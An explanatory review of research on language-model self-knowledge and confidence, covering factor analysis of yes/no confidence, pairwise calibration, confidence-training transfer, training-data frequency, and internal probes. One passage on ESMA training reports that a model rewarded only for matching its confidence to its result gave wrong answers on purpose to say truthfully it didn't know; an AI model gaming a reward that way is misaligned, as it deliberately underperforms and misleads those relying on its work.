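Yes/no answers are hard to compare between models that answer yes at different rates. Suppose models A and B rank questions identically by difficulty, but A answers yes to the easiest 90% and B only to the easiest 50%. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.33, because they differ on 40% of the questions.

Tetrachoric correlation gets around this in three steps:

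1. Assume that each model has a hidden signal of how doable a question is, that this signal follows a bell curve across questions, and that the model says yes whenever the signal passes its own threshold.
2. Work out each model's threshold from how often it says yes.
3. Find the correlation between the two hidden signals that would produce the observed share of questions to which both models said yes.

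For A and B, the answer is 1.

Repeating this for every pair of models gives a table of correlations. Factor analysis finds the underlying scale, or factor, that accounts for as much of the table as possible, then a second for what remains, and so on. If the signals from all 20 models measured difficulty on the same scale and the models differed only in their thresholds, the first factor would account for nearly everything. If the signals were uncorrelated, each factor would account for about 5%.

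| Benchmark | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% |
| MATH | 25% | 12% |

Moran and Whiting describe confidence on the factual benchmarks as close to one shared factor. This fits SQuAD and MMLU-Pro best, although the first factor explains only about half of the variation. They argue that its true share is higher, because models that answer yes almost every time, or no almost every time, produce noisy correlations, and the noise ends up in the later factors. LegalBench doesn't fit the description, since its first two factors are nearly equal.

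MATH has no dominant factor, so the models seem to agree much less about which of its problems they can solve. But the figures for MATH, Omni-MATH and SciCode are only exploratory. On Omni-MATH and SciCode, the method gives some factors a clearly negative share of the variation, which is impossible and suggests that the bell-curve assumption is wrong.

A shared factor doesn't by itself indicate poor self-knowledge. If models have the same weaknesses, accurate self-knowledge will look much the same in all of them. The models do tend to fail on the same questions, and on SQuAD a single factor accounts for about 68% of the variation in their actual performance.

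### Confidence on contested questions

Moran and Whiting therefore checked next whether the shared confidence scale matched the shared performance scale, by scoring every question on both and correlating the scores. They repeated the calculation with only the contested questions, where 10% to 90% of the models said yes and 10% to 90% got the answer right.

| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
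|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |

On SQuAD, confidence accounts for 35% of the variation in performance across all questions, but only 5% when questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong are excluded. The models can spot those questions, but they are much worse at sorting the rest, where a confidence score would be most useful.

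Some of this fall was bound to happen, because dropping the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, and a correlation shrinks over a narrower range even when the underlying relationship is the same. The comparison doesn't correct for this. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with 1,000 SQuAD questions in total but 1,015 contested ones, so it's hard to judge how much the range narrowed.

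The one clear exception is the second version of the test, where the correlation barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.34. In this version, the models saw a worked solution to each MATH problem, with the final answer blanked out, before judging whether they could have solved it alone. Perhaps the worked solution showed them what the problem required.

### Comparing models in pairs

The most direct test of self-knowledge compares two models, checking whether A does better than B on questions that A predicts it can answer and B predicts it can't. For each question, Moran and Whiting subtract B's confidence (1 for yes, 0 for no) from A's, and B's result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from A's. They then correlate the two sets of differences using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. They call this pairwise calibration, though in the terms used here it is a kind of discrimination.

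Covariance, a simpler measure of association, shows why this isolates self-knowledge. With $P$ for a model's results and $C$ for its confidence:

$$\text{Cov}(P_A-P_B,\;C_A-C_B)=\text{Cov}(P_A,C_A)+\text{Cov}(P_B,C_B)-\text{Cov}(P_A,C_B)-\text{Cov}(P_B,C_A)$$

The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the last two measure how well it predicts the other model's results. If each model's confidence predicts the other's results as well as its own, the terms cancel and the total is zero, even if both models have an excellent AUROC.

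The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values are tiny, though slightly above chance. This signal can also arise without self-knowledge. If B never answers anything and always says it can't, every term involving B is zero and the formula measures only how well A's confidence predicts A's results, which might come entirely from a general sense of difficulty. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

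They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, but kept each model's confidence attached to its result. This removes the last two terms of the formula. Except on MATH, the average τ rose well above its real value, so in the real data those terms must cancel much of the first two. A model's confidence was informative, but largely about which questions the models in general could answer.

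Moran and Whiting also tested whether a model predicts its own success better than the models do as a group. They asked one typical model per benchmark (two for SQuAD) the confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this with the average of all the models' yes/no answers. They also trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's explanation, such as how often the explanation contained words like "maybe" or "wait". The table shows the AUROC of each method.

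| Benchmark | Model | Its own confidence | All models' confidence | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

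The crowd ties with the model on MMLU-Pro and beats it everywhere else. Averaging over many models cancels out their individual mistakes, so a model with some private knowledge could still lose to the crowd. But if a model had privileged access to its own abilities, it should win at least sometimes.

Law has the lowest AUROC here, although it belongs to the atlas's best domain. This is only weak evidence against the atlas, because the law result comes from a different model than the results for most of the other benchmarks.

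The classifier's results suggest that the explanations contain useful information that the models' yes/no answers don't reflect. That information doesn't transfer well between subjects. A classifier trained on explanations from one mathematics benchmark had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 when tested on the other, and one trained on SQuAD reached 0.67 on LegalBench. Training on LegalBench and testing on SQuAD gave only 0.51, and every other combination was also close to chance.

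The study's main weakness is that a single yes or no is a coarse measure. If a model says yes to nearly everything, its answers reveal little about its self-knowledge, and a graded answer might reveal more. Moran and Whiting therefore limit their conclusion to yes/no questions. They found almost no sign of self-knowledge in the models' answers, but this doesn't show that the models have none.

### Solving the problem to answer the question

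MATH was the exception in the pairwise test, because differences in confidence still predicted differences in performance even between models of similar accuracy, with τ above 0.3 for several pairs. At first sight, this looks like real self-knowledge in the kind of subject where self-monitoring was worst in the atlas.

The signal came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the median τ was 0.129. It was not statistically significant for pairs of two reasoning models or two non-reasoning models. Moran and Whiting found from the explanations that the reasoning models were often solving the problem before reporting whether they had succeeded. This was possible because the instructions asked for a brief explanation before the yes or no.

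To count these cases, they wrote a detector that looks for five signs of solving:

- phrases such as "therefore" or "we get"
- mathematical notation
- words such as "substitute" or "simplify"
- numbered steps
- a length of more than 120 words

Three or more signs count as an attempt. The researchers checked a sample by hand but had no correct labels to test the detector against, so its counts are approximate.

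Moran and Whiting conclude that the exception isn't metacognition. They ask whether a model can tell what it is capable of without doing it, as a person may know they can name the capital of Peru before "Lima" comes to mind. A model that works out the answer and then reports that it can answer is only reporting a result. They had hoped that reasoning models would develop self-knowledge that doesn't depend on working out the answer first, and they suggest that training on right-or-wrong rewards discourages it. Under such rewards, a hedged answer gets no more reward than a confident mistake, so a model gains nothing by holding back.

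The opposite view is that trying a problem is a good way to find out whether you can solve it. A mathematician asked about an unfamiliar integral will probably also try a substitution or two before replying. Moran and Whiting cite earlier work by Yoon and colleagues that treats the same behaviour as a strength of reasoning models. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer doesn't need to know how the model arrived at its confidence.

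Which view is right depends partly on how the confidence estimate will be used. If it is meant to decide whether to send a problem to a cheap model or an expensive one, solving the problem first defeats the purpose. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that, on mathematics problems, a model trained to state its confidence first needed about 10 tokens to do so, while a model trained to answer first needed about 840.

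The lack of a signal between pairs of reasoning models is a problem for the more generous view. If a model could tell from its attempt whether it would be right, then when one reasoning model solved a problem and another failed, the first should tend to say yes and the second no. The signal may be missing because models are just as likely to say yes after reaching a wrong answer as after reaching the right one, or because strong models rarely disagree on MATH, which leaves little data for detecting it.

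A yes/no answer given "before" a mathematics problem may actually reflect the model's confidence after it has worked out an answer. Factual questions leave much less to work out, so the same instructions can measure different things in different subjects.

### Does confidence training carry over between subjects?

Researchers can also test whether self-monitoring is one ability by training a model to judge its answers in one subject. If it is one ability, the model should get better at judging its answers in other subjects.

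In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained small models on trivia from TriviaQA. Each model answered a question and, in a separate conversation, was asked whether it knew the answer. The instructions asked for only "yes" or "no", so the model could not work anything out in writing first.

Their method, called ESMA, makes 32 copies of a model with small random changes and scores each copy on both tasks. A correct answer earns one point, and so does a yes or no that matches the result. The method then shifts the model towards the changes that scored well and repeats the process 750 times. If only the match earned points, a model could give wrong answers on purpose and truthfully say that it didn't know, which is more or less what happened in one test.

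Park and colleagues then tested the models, without further training, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that need some reasoning. The table shows the Type 2 version of $d'$, which is 0 when the yes/no answers carry no information about correctness; a value of about 1 is moderate.

| Model | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after | ARC-Challenge before | ARC-Challenge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
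| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

All three models improved on science. The two smaller ones gained only about a fifth as much as they had on trivia, while the 7B model gained slightly more than it had on trivia. The 7B model's accuracy on the science questions also rose from 78% to 87%, so it was judging a different set of mistakes from before. Park and colleagues treat the result as evidence of transfer but warn against equating self-monitoring in recall with self-monitoring in reasoning, where it may become clear only during the work whether the model can reach a solution.

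Another of their experiments bears on whether models can have knowledge of their own. They taught the 1.5B model facts about fictional events using half of the questions in FictionalQA, after which it could answer about half. They then trained its self-monitoring on ordinary trivia, and its $d'$ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

A general sense of what is hard for language models should help little here, because which facts the model had learned depended on its own training. This is probably the best evidence that a model can learn to use information about itself. That information may be simple, though, since the model might just recognise questions from its training.

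Two other studies went in the opposite direction, from mathematics to facts. Li and colleagues had each model state its confidence before answering. They sampled a group of responses to each problem and rewarded the model for stating a confidence close to the share of correct responses, with a separate reward for correct answers. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) had the model state its confidence after answering and rate its reasoning separately. They rewarded correct answers and penalised the squared error of the confidence, with an extra penalty for giving a high rating to the reasoning behind a wrong answer.

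The table gives averages over several mathematics benchmarks and over two or three sets of factual questions.

| Study | Model | Mathematics AUROC | Factual AUROC | Factual ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.52 → 0.82 | 0.53 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.09 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.54 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.14 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.69 | 0.58 → 0.26 |
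| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0.52 → 0.78 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.47 → 0.15 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.56 → 0.19 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3 8B | 0.51 → 0.83 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.44 → 0.23 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.56 → 0.23 |

Calibration on factual questions improved greatly in all seven cases. Discrimination improved less consistently. In Li and colleagues' study, the gain on factual questions was around 40% to 60% of the gain in mathematics. In Lee and Lee's study, it was about a tenth for Qwen3 and the distilled Llama model. Their Qwen2.5 model's discrimination hardly improved on factual questions or in mathematics, so that result isn't really a failure of transfer.

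Results in natural science look similar. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Lee and Lee's mathematics training reduced the ECE of all three models by 0.15 to 0.35. AUROC moved from 0.54 to 0.53 for Qwen2.5, from 0.63 to 0.64 for Qwen3 and from 0.55 to 0.60 for the Llama model.

Calibration probably carries over so easily because these models started out overconfident in every subject. A model can correct most of that by learning to state lower confidence everywhere, without knowing which answers are wrong. One of Lee and Lee's checks supports this explanation. They randomly shuffled the trained Qwen2.5 model's confidence scores among the questions in subjects outside mathematics. The ECE was 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the unshuffled scores and 0.49 before training. So about nine-tenths of the improvement remained even though the scores were no longer related to the questions.

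Timing alone cannot explain the difference between the two studies, although the model gives its confidence before answering in one and after answering in the other. Both studies also tested RLCR, an earlier method that asks for confidence after the answer, on versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained on mathematics. RLCR's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.66 in Li and colleagues' study and 0.56 in Lee and Lee's, so other differences in set-up must matter. One may be that Li and colleagues started from a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions.

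Training on a subject other than mathematics can also improve self-monitoring elsewhere. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on programming, the model's AUROC on factual questions rose from 0.63 to 0.76, a bigger gain than mathematics training gave. Lee and Lee trained their Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several passages. Its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.65 on school maths problems but only from 0.58 to 0.60 on competition problems.

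All of these models are small (at most 8 billion parameters), and most of them discriminated poorly before training, so they could improve a lot just by learning to report a signal they already had. Better transfer in AUROC therefore shows that reporting confidence is partly a general skill, but the signal they report could still be the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting describe.

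### General overconfidence and specific discrimination

Research on people has found a similar split. Someone who is overconfident on one kind of task tends to be overconfident on others, so calibration seems to be fairly general. Discrimination may be more specific to the task.

Some language models also tend to be more confident than others across subjects. In Moran and Whiting's study, models that answered yes more often than others on one benchmark usually did so on the other benchmarks too, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. This tendency affects calibration in every subject but doesn't necessarily affect AUROC.

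Models' scores on MEDLEY-BENCH, a benchmark of metacognition in language models, are highly correlated across domains, which seems to point to a more general ability. This doesn't conflict with Moran and Whiting's results, since some models could be better than others at judging difficulty in every subject without knowing anything specific to themselves.

A high correlation across models doesn't rule out a gap between subjects. If every model's AUROC were exactly 0.1 lower in mathematics than in law, the correlation between the two subjects would still be perfect.

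## Does the amount of training text explain the differences?

Training text covers some subjects far more than others, which might explain why models judge their own answers better in some subjects. According to this hypothesis, when a fact appears often in the training text, a model learns the fact and develops an internal signal that it has learned it. In subjects with little text, both would be weaker, so the model would make more mistakes and be worse at spotting them.

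Evidence that models make more errors on rare facts doesn't show that they are worse at judging their answers about those facts. A model that gets only 30% of its answers about obscure rivers right can still have an AUROC of 1 if it always gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

Even if both claims are true, the total amount of text on a subject needn't predict its AUROC. Suppose a model's confidence depends only on how familiar a fact is. It gives 90% confidence on common facts and 30% on rare ones, and its answers are right at those same rates. As with the pooled law and physics questions earlier, its AUROC is 0.5 on either kind alone but 0.81 on an equal mixture. A subject can therefore score well because its questions range from famous facts to obscure ones, rather than because models have read a lot about it.

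### More text makes models more accurate

There is good evidence that models answer factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents cover the relevant fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the main subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

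Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder than others. People who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped a lot on the sampled questions that originally had many relevant documents, and very little on those that had few.

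These models are now old, and the study measured only accuracy, so it provides no evidence about self-monitoring.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nothing about a person's name gives away the date, so a model can only memorise it. The bound depends on the singleton rate, $s$, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

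$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ s-\delta-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{6\ln n+35}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $K$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration at one probability threshold. If 20% of 100 million examples are singletons, a perfectly calibrated model must have an error rate of at least 18%.

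The bound builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of how likely the next thing is to be new. If many people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, many other people's probably don't appear at all, and a model that guesses those dates will nearly always be wrong. In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once.

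But sparse training text can make these errors unavoidable without making a model worse at judging its own answers. For example, a model might memorise every birthday in its training text and spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates for everyone else. It would get almost all of those other birthdays wrong, but its low token probabilities would identify those answers perfectly.

The bound also doesn't cover most of mathematics. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) contrast two facts in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. A model has to read somewhere that *The Shining* came out in 1977, but it can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 even if nobody has written that down.

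Errors of the second kind can have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the mistake to a weaker model rather than missing facts. The task is difficult partly because these models read tokens rather than individual letters.

### An internal sign of knowing a name

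The second claim, that models have an internal sign of what they know, has some direct evidence. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, to look for features that were active on one group of names but not the other.

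The study found features that responded to known or unknown names across all four types of name. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature was also active more often on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The song result is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of text frequency, because the other names were sorted by how well the model answered, not by how often they appeared in training.

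The features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it refused nearly every question about unknown names and could even refuse a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature seems to stop later parts of the model from retrieving facts about a name by reducing how much they draw on it.

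Before an earlier Gemma model answered a question, a different feature in the model predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. So models have some usable information about which questions they can answer correctly.

Models make little use of this internal sign of knowing when asked directly whether they know a name. The smaller Gemma 2 model tended to answer yes even for names it didn't know, and changing the internal features behind this sign shifted its answers only slightly. The atlas used stated confidence, so the sign can improve a model's AUROC there only if it affects the number the model writes.

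Ferrando and colleagues also warn that this kind of self-knowledge may apply only to recalling facts. A feature that detects unfamiliar names has little to detect in an algebra problem made up of familiar symbols.

How often a fact appears in training text seems to affect how models store it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its currency. The more often the two items appeared together in training, the closer the model's internal representation of the relation was to linear, with a correlation of 0.82. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.46 in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, though the two studies scored linearity differently. More text may therefore make a model's representation of facts more linear without necessarily improving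 its sense of which facts it knows.

### When familiarity misleads

Familiarity can also make self-monitoring worse. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. When ChatGPT was wrong, it named a person or place more popular than the right one about 40% to 70% of the time, depending on the question type.

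Wrong answers also tended to get higher token-probability confidence if they often appeared alongside the subject of the question on Wikipedia. A model might confidently name a film's producer as its director because the producer and the film often appear together. For ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, and it was weaker but positive for the other five models. The pattern did not hold for birthplaces, probably because players and cities rarely appear together.

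Ni and colleagues then used the popularity data to adjust the confidence scores, and the average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. The frequency of a fact therefore contains information about correctness that the models' own confidence does not reflect.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on questions whose wrong options varied in how famous they were. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 regardless of how famous the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least famous options to 3% for the most famous.

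Much of that fall comes from the test's design, since most of the right answers were obscure and some versions made every wrong option more famous than the right one. A better test used only questions that a model had already answered correctly without seeing any options. When Abdallah and colleagues added three wrong options to these questions, all more famous than the right answer, the five models tested picked a wrong one 48% of the time. Ignorance alone can't explain these errors, because the models had already recalled the right answers.

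More training text may not always help a model judge its own answers. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports that partial or outdated memory causes much stronger overconfidence than complete ignorance. Models might therefore judge their answers worst in subjects with a moderate amount of text, where they have read enough to produce a plausible answer but not enough to get it right.

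### Tracing stated confidence to training text

If more text about a subject improves stated confidence, that confidence should depend on text about the subject. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested this with a method called TracVC. They applied it to OLMo and other models with openly available training data, in four steps:

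1. The model answers a question and then states the probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer is right.
2. A search finds the 10 training examples whose wording best matches the question and answer (content examples), and the 10 that best match the request for a probability and the model's reply (confidence examples).
3. For each example, the researchers calculate how training on it would change the model, and compare this with the change that would come from training on the model's own answer and stated confidence. The more similar the two changes, the more influence they assume the example had.
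4. They compare every content example with every confidence example and count how often each kind has more influence.

Content groundness is the number of comparisons the content examples win divided by the number the confidence examples win. A value above 1 means that text about the question usually had more influence. The table combines the results for the original training text and the later training data. The last column is calculated here from the overall ratio.

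| Model | All five question sets | Science questions (SciQ) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Comparisons won by confidence examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 56% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 46% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 41% |

For the largest of the three models, text about confidence had more influence than text about the question in 56% of comparisons. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may be imitating how people express certainty. If so, training it on more chemistry text might improve its chemistry answers without making its stated confidence in them more accurate.

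Science had lower content groundness than trivia for all three models, but the differences were only 0.06 to 0.13. Xia and colleagues didn't test whether models with higher content groundness have a better AUROC, so these differences don't show that the models judge their science answers less well than their trivia answers.

The method is also fairly rough. Its search matches words, so it can miss relevant text that uses different terms, and its estimates of a single example's influence are noisy. For OLMo2-13B, the content examples had more influence on average, but less influence in most of the comparisons.

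Training after pretraining may also affect confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their base models, and it identified this training as the root cause. That could explain general overconfidence, but not why models tell their right answers from their wrong ones better in some subjects than in others.

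### Translated questions and local facts

A question can be unfamiliar because of its language or because of the fact it asks about. Kale (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Beyond Calibration* using Marathi, a language spoken mainly in western India. Kale gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions on trivia, mathematics and logic in English and in Marathi translation. Native speakers also wrote 201 new questions about local events from Marathi news reports. The table shows the ECE on factual questions, where lower is better.

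| Model | When it gave its confidence | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4 | After answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | After answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translating the questions changed GPT-5.4's calibration little and Claude's modestly. In mathematics and logic, it changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 0.04 for either model. Questions about local events had a much larger effect. This seems to support the hypothesis that the amount of training text explains the differences, since models have probably read very little about these events.

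The evidence is weaker for discrimination. The AUROC of after-answer confidence fell from 0.606 on English trivia to 0.579 on the local questions for GPT-5.4, and from 0.703 to 0.616 for Claude. The 95% intervals for the English scores extend about 0.05 on either side. The local scores should be about twice as uncertain because there were far fewer local questions, so even Claude's larger drop could be due to chance.

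As in the earlier comparisons of calibration between subjects, the large increase in ECE could come mostly from lower accuracy. Kale also warns that the local questions differ from the translated ones in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from their being local.

Other studies found bigger differences between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested models on the same MMLU questions in several languages. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Mandarin had the highest rate despite having a huge amount of text, so the amount of text is at best a rough guide. This error rate also depends on the model's accuracy. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured discrimination directly in *Truth in Contrast* and found it weak in lower-resource languages for every method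 they tested. Their results might differ from Kale's partly because they used the probabilities models gave to factual statements, while Kale used stated confidence.

### Mathematics doesn't fit

Formal reasoning had the lowest average AUROC in the atlas, though it was practically tied with natural science. If the amount of training text explained the ordering, formal reasoning should have done well, because there is a vast amount of mathematical writing online and developers often add more. For example, the data that Xia and colleagues list for OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-13B include a final training stage devoted to mathematics problems.

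Applied professional subjects are also a problem for the hypothesis. They had the best AUROC of the six domains, but Cacioli found that they had the lowest accuracy, at 83%. If more text improved both accuracy and self-monitoring, the domain with the best AUROC should also be one of the most accurate.

A mathematics problem may be new to a model even if its topic is common. Thousands of pages explain how to solve quadratic equations, but perhaps none of them contains the particular equation in the exam. Someone could still defend the hypothesis on these grounds, but it would then be about whether a model can recall the answer or has to work it out, rather than how much it has read about the subject.

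The hypothesis might still explain some of the differences between factual subjects, such as the low scores for science in Cacioli's trivia study. Perhaps the models' training text contained less about the scientific facts. Researchers could check this by counting how often each fact appears in an open training corpus, such as the one *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses to estimate frequencies even for models whose training data are secret.

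### Retrieved and derived answers

Cacioli suggests that the differences depend on how a model reaches its answer. Questions in law, medicine and accounting tend to depend on specific knowledge, and whether the model has that knowledge may leave a clear internal trace. In formal reasoning, a model can go through several plausible steps and reach a wrong answer without missing any fact, so there may be no internal sign of the mistake.

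This retrieval-trace hypothesis would explain why a large amount of mathematical text doesn't lead to good self-monitoring in mathematics. It also fits the features that Ferrando and colleagues found, which detect whether a model recognises a name. But Cacioli calls the idea "a hypothesis, not a mechanism" and didn't examine any model's internal activations.

There are also reasons to doubt this explanation. Science came last on trivia questions too, where models mostly have to recall the answer. Applied subjects also require more than recall. Many law exam questions require applying a rule to an invented case, and accounting questions often need calculation.

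Kale's study gives another reason for doubt. Two annotators sorted 200 of the models' wrong answers by type of error. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, at 0.84 before answering and 0.76 afterwards, while those with faulty reasoning had the lowest. If failed recall left a clearer trace than failed reasoning, we would expect answers with invented facts to have lower confidence than those with faulty reasoning. But AUROC depends on how confidence in wrong answers compares with confidence in right ones, so averages for wrong answers alone don't settle the question.

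## Can a model tell in advance whether it will solve a problem?

If failed recall leaves a clearer trace inside a model than failed reasoning does, the difference should be largest before the model starts to answer. A model asked for the year of Charles Darwin's birth either has the date stored or doesn't, but a model given a geometry problem may know every theorem it needs and still go wrong at the ninth step. A model's confidence before answering should therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones well when they depend on recall, and less well when they depend on a derivation.

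Long derivations also magnify small errors in a model's estimate of its own reliability. If every step succeeds with the same probability $q$, independently of the others, a solution with $k$ steps succeeds with probability $q^k$. With 20 steps, a model that gets 98% of its steps right has a 67% chance of solving the problem, and one that gets 95% right has a 36% chance. A model that gets 95% of its steps right but believes it gets 98% right would therefore overestimate its chance of solving the problem by 31 percentage points.

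Luck sets a limit too. Most models choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Imagine a forecaster who knows the exact chance of success on every problem, with chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Its AUROC would be

$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p-p^2)\,dp=\frac{5}{6}\approx 0.83$$

Here $2p$ describes how often right answers come from problems with chance $p$, and $2p-p^2$ is the share of wrong answers that come from problems with a chance below $p$. No advance forecast could do better on these problems, so a modest AUROC in mathematics doesn't always mean that a model monitors itself poorly.

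### A probe trained on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for an advance signal in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their linear probe works like this:

1. A model reads a question, and the researchers record its activations at the last token, before it writes anything.
2. The model answers with randomness switched off, and the researchers mark the answer.
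3. They average the activations for the questions it got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$.
4. They subtract one average from the other to get a direction, $w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$, that points from failure towards success.
5. They score a new question by how far its activations $h$ lie along that direction, starting from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

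$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The researchers trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on five other sets of questions without retraining. They compared it with the model's stated confidence, given as a percentage before answering, and with a classifier that learned from the same trivia results but used only the question's text, not the model's activations. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

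| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country won an Olympic gold medal | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
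| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier did well on trivia but much worse than the probe on cities, birth years and arithmetic. The activations must therefore contain some information about the model's chances of answering correctly that the classifier couldn't get from the wording. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions despite instructions to answer. The probe tended to score those questions lowest, which suggests that it measures something like confidence.

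The probe was close to useless on word problems but worked almost as well on arithmetic as on questions about cities, so mathematics as a subject can't be the reason. The trivia-trained predictor that Kadavath and colleagues built in 2022 showed the same pattern. Problems with several steps seem to cause the trouble. The arithmetic questions may also have been easy to rank, since they ranged from sums like 5 plus 2 to products of three-digit numbers.

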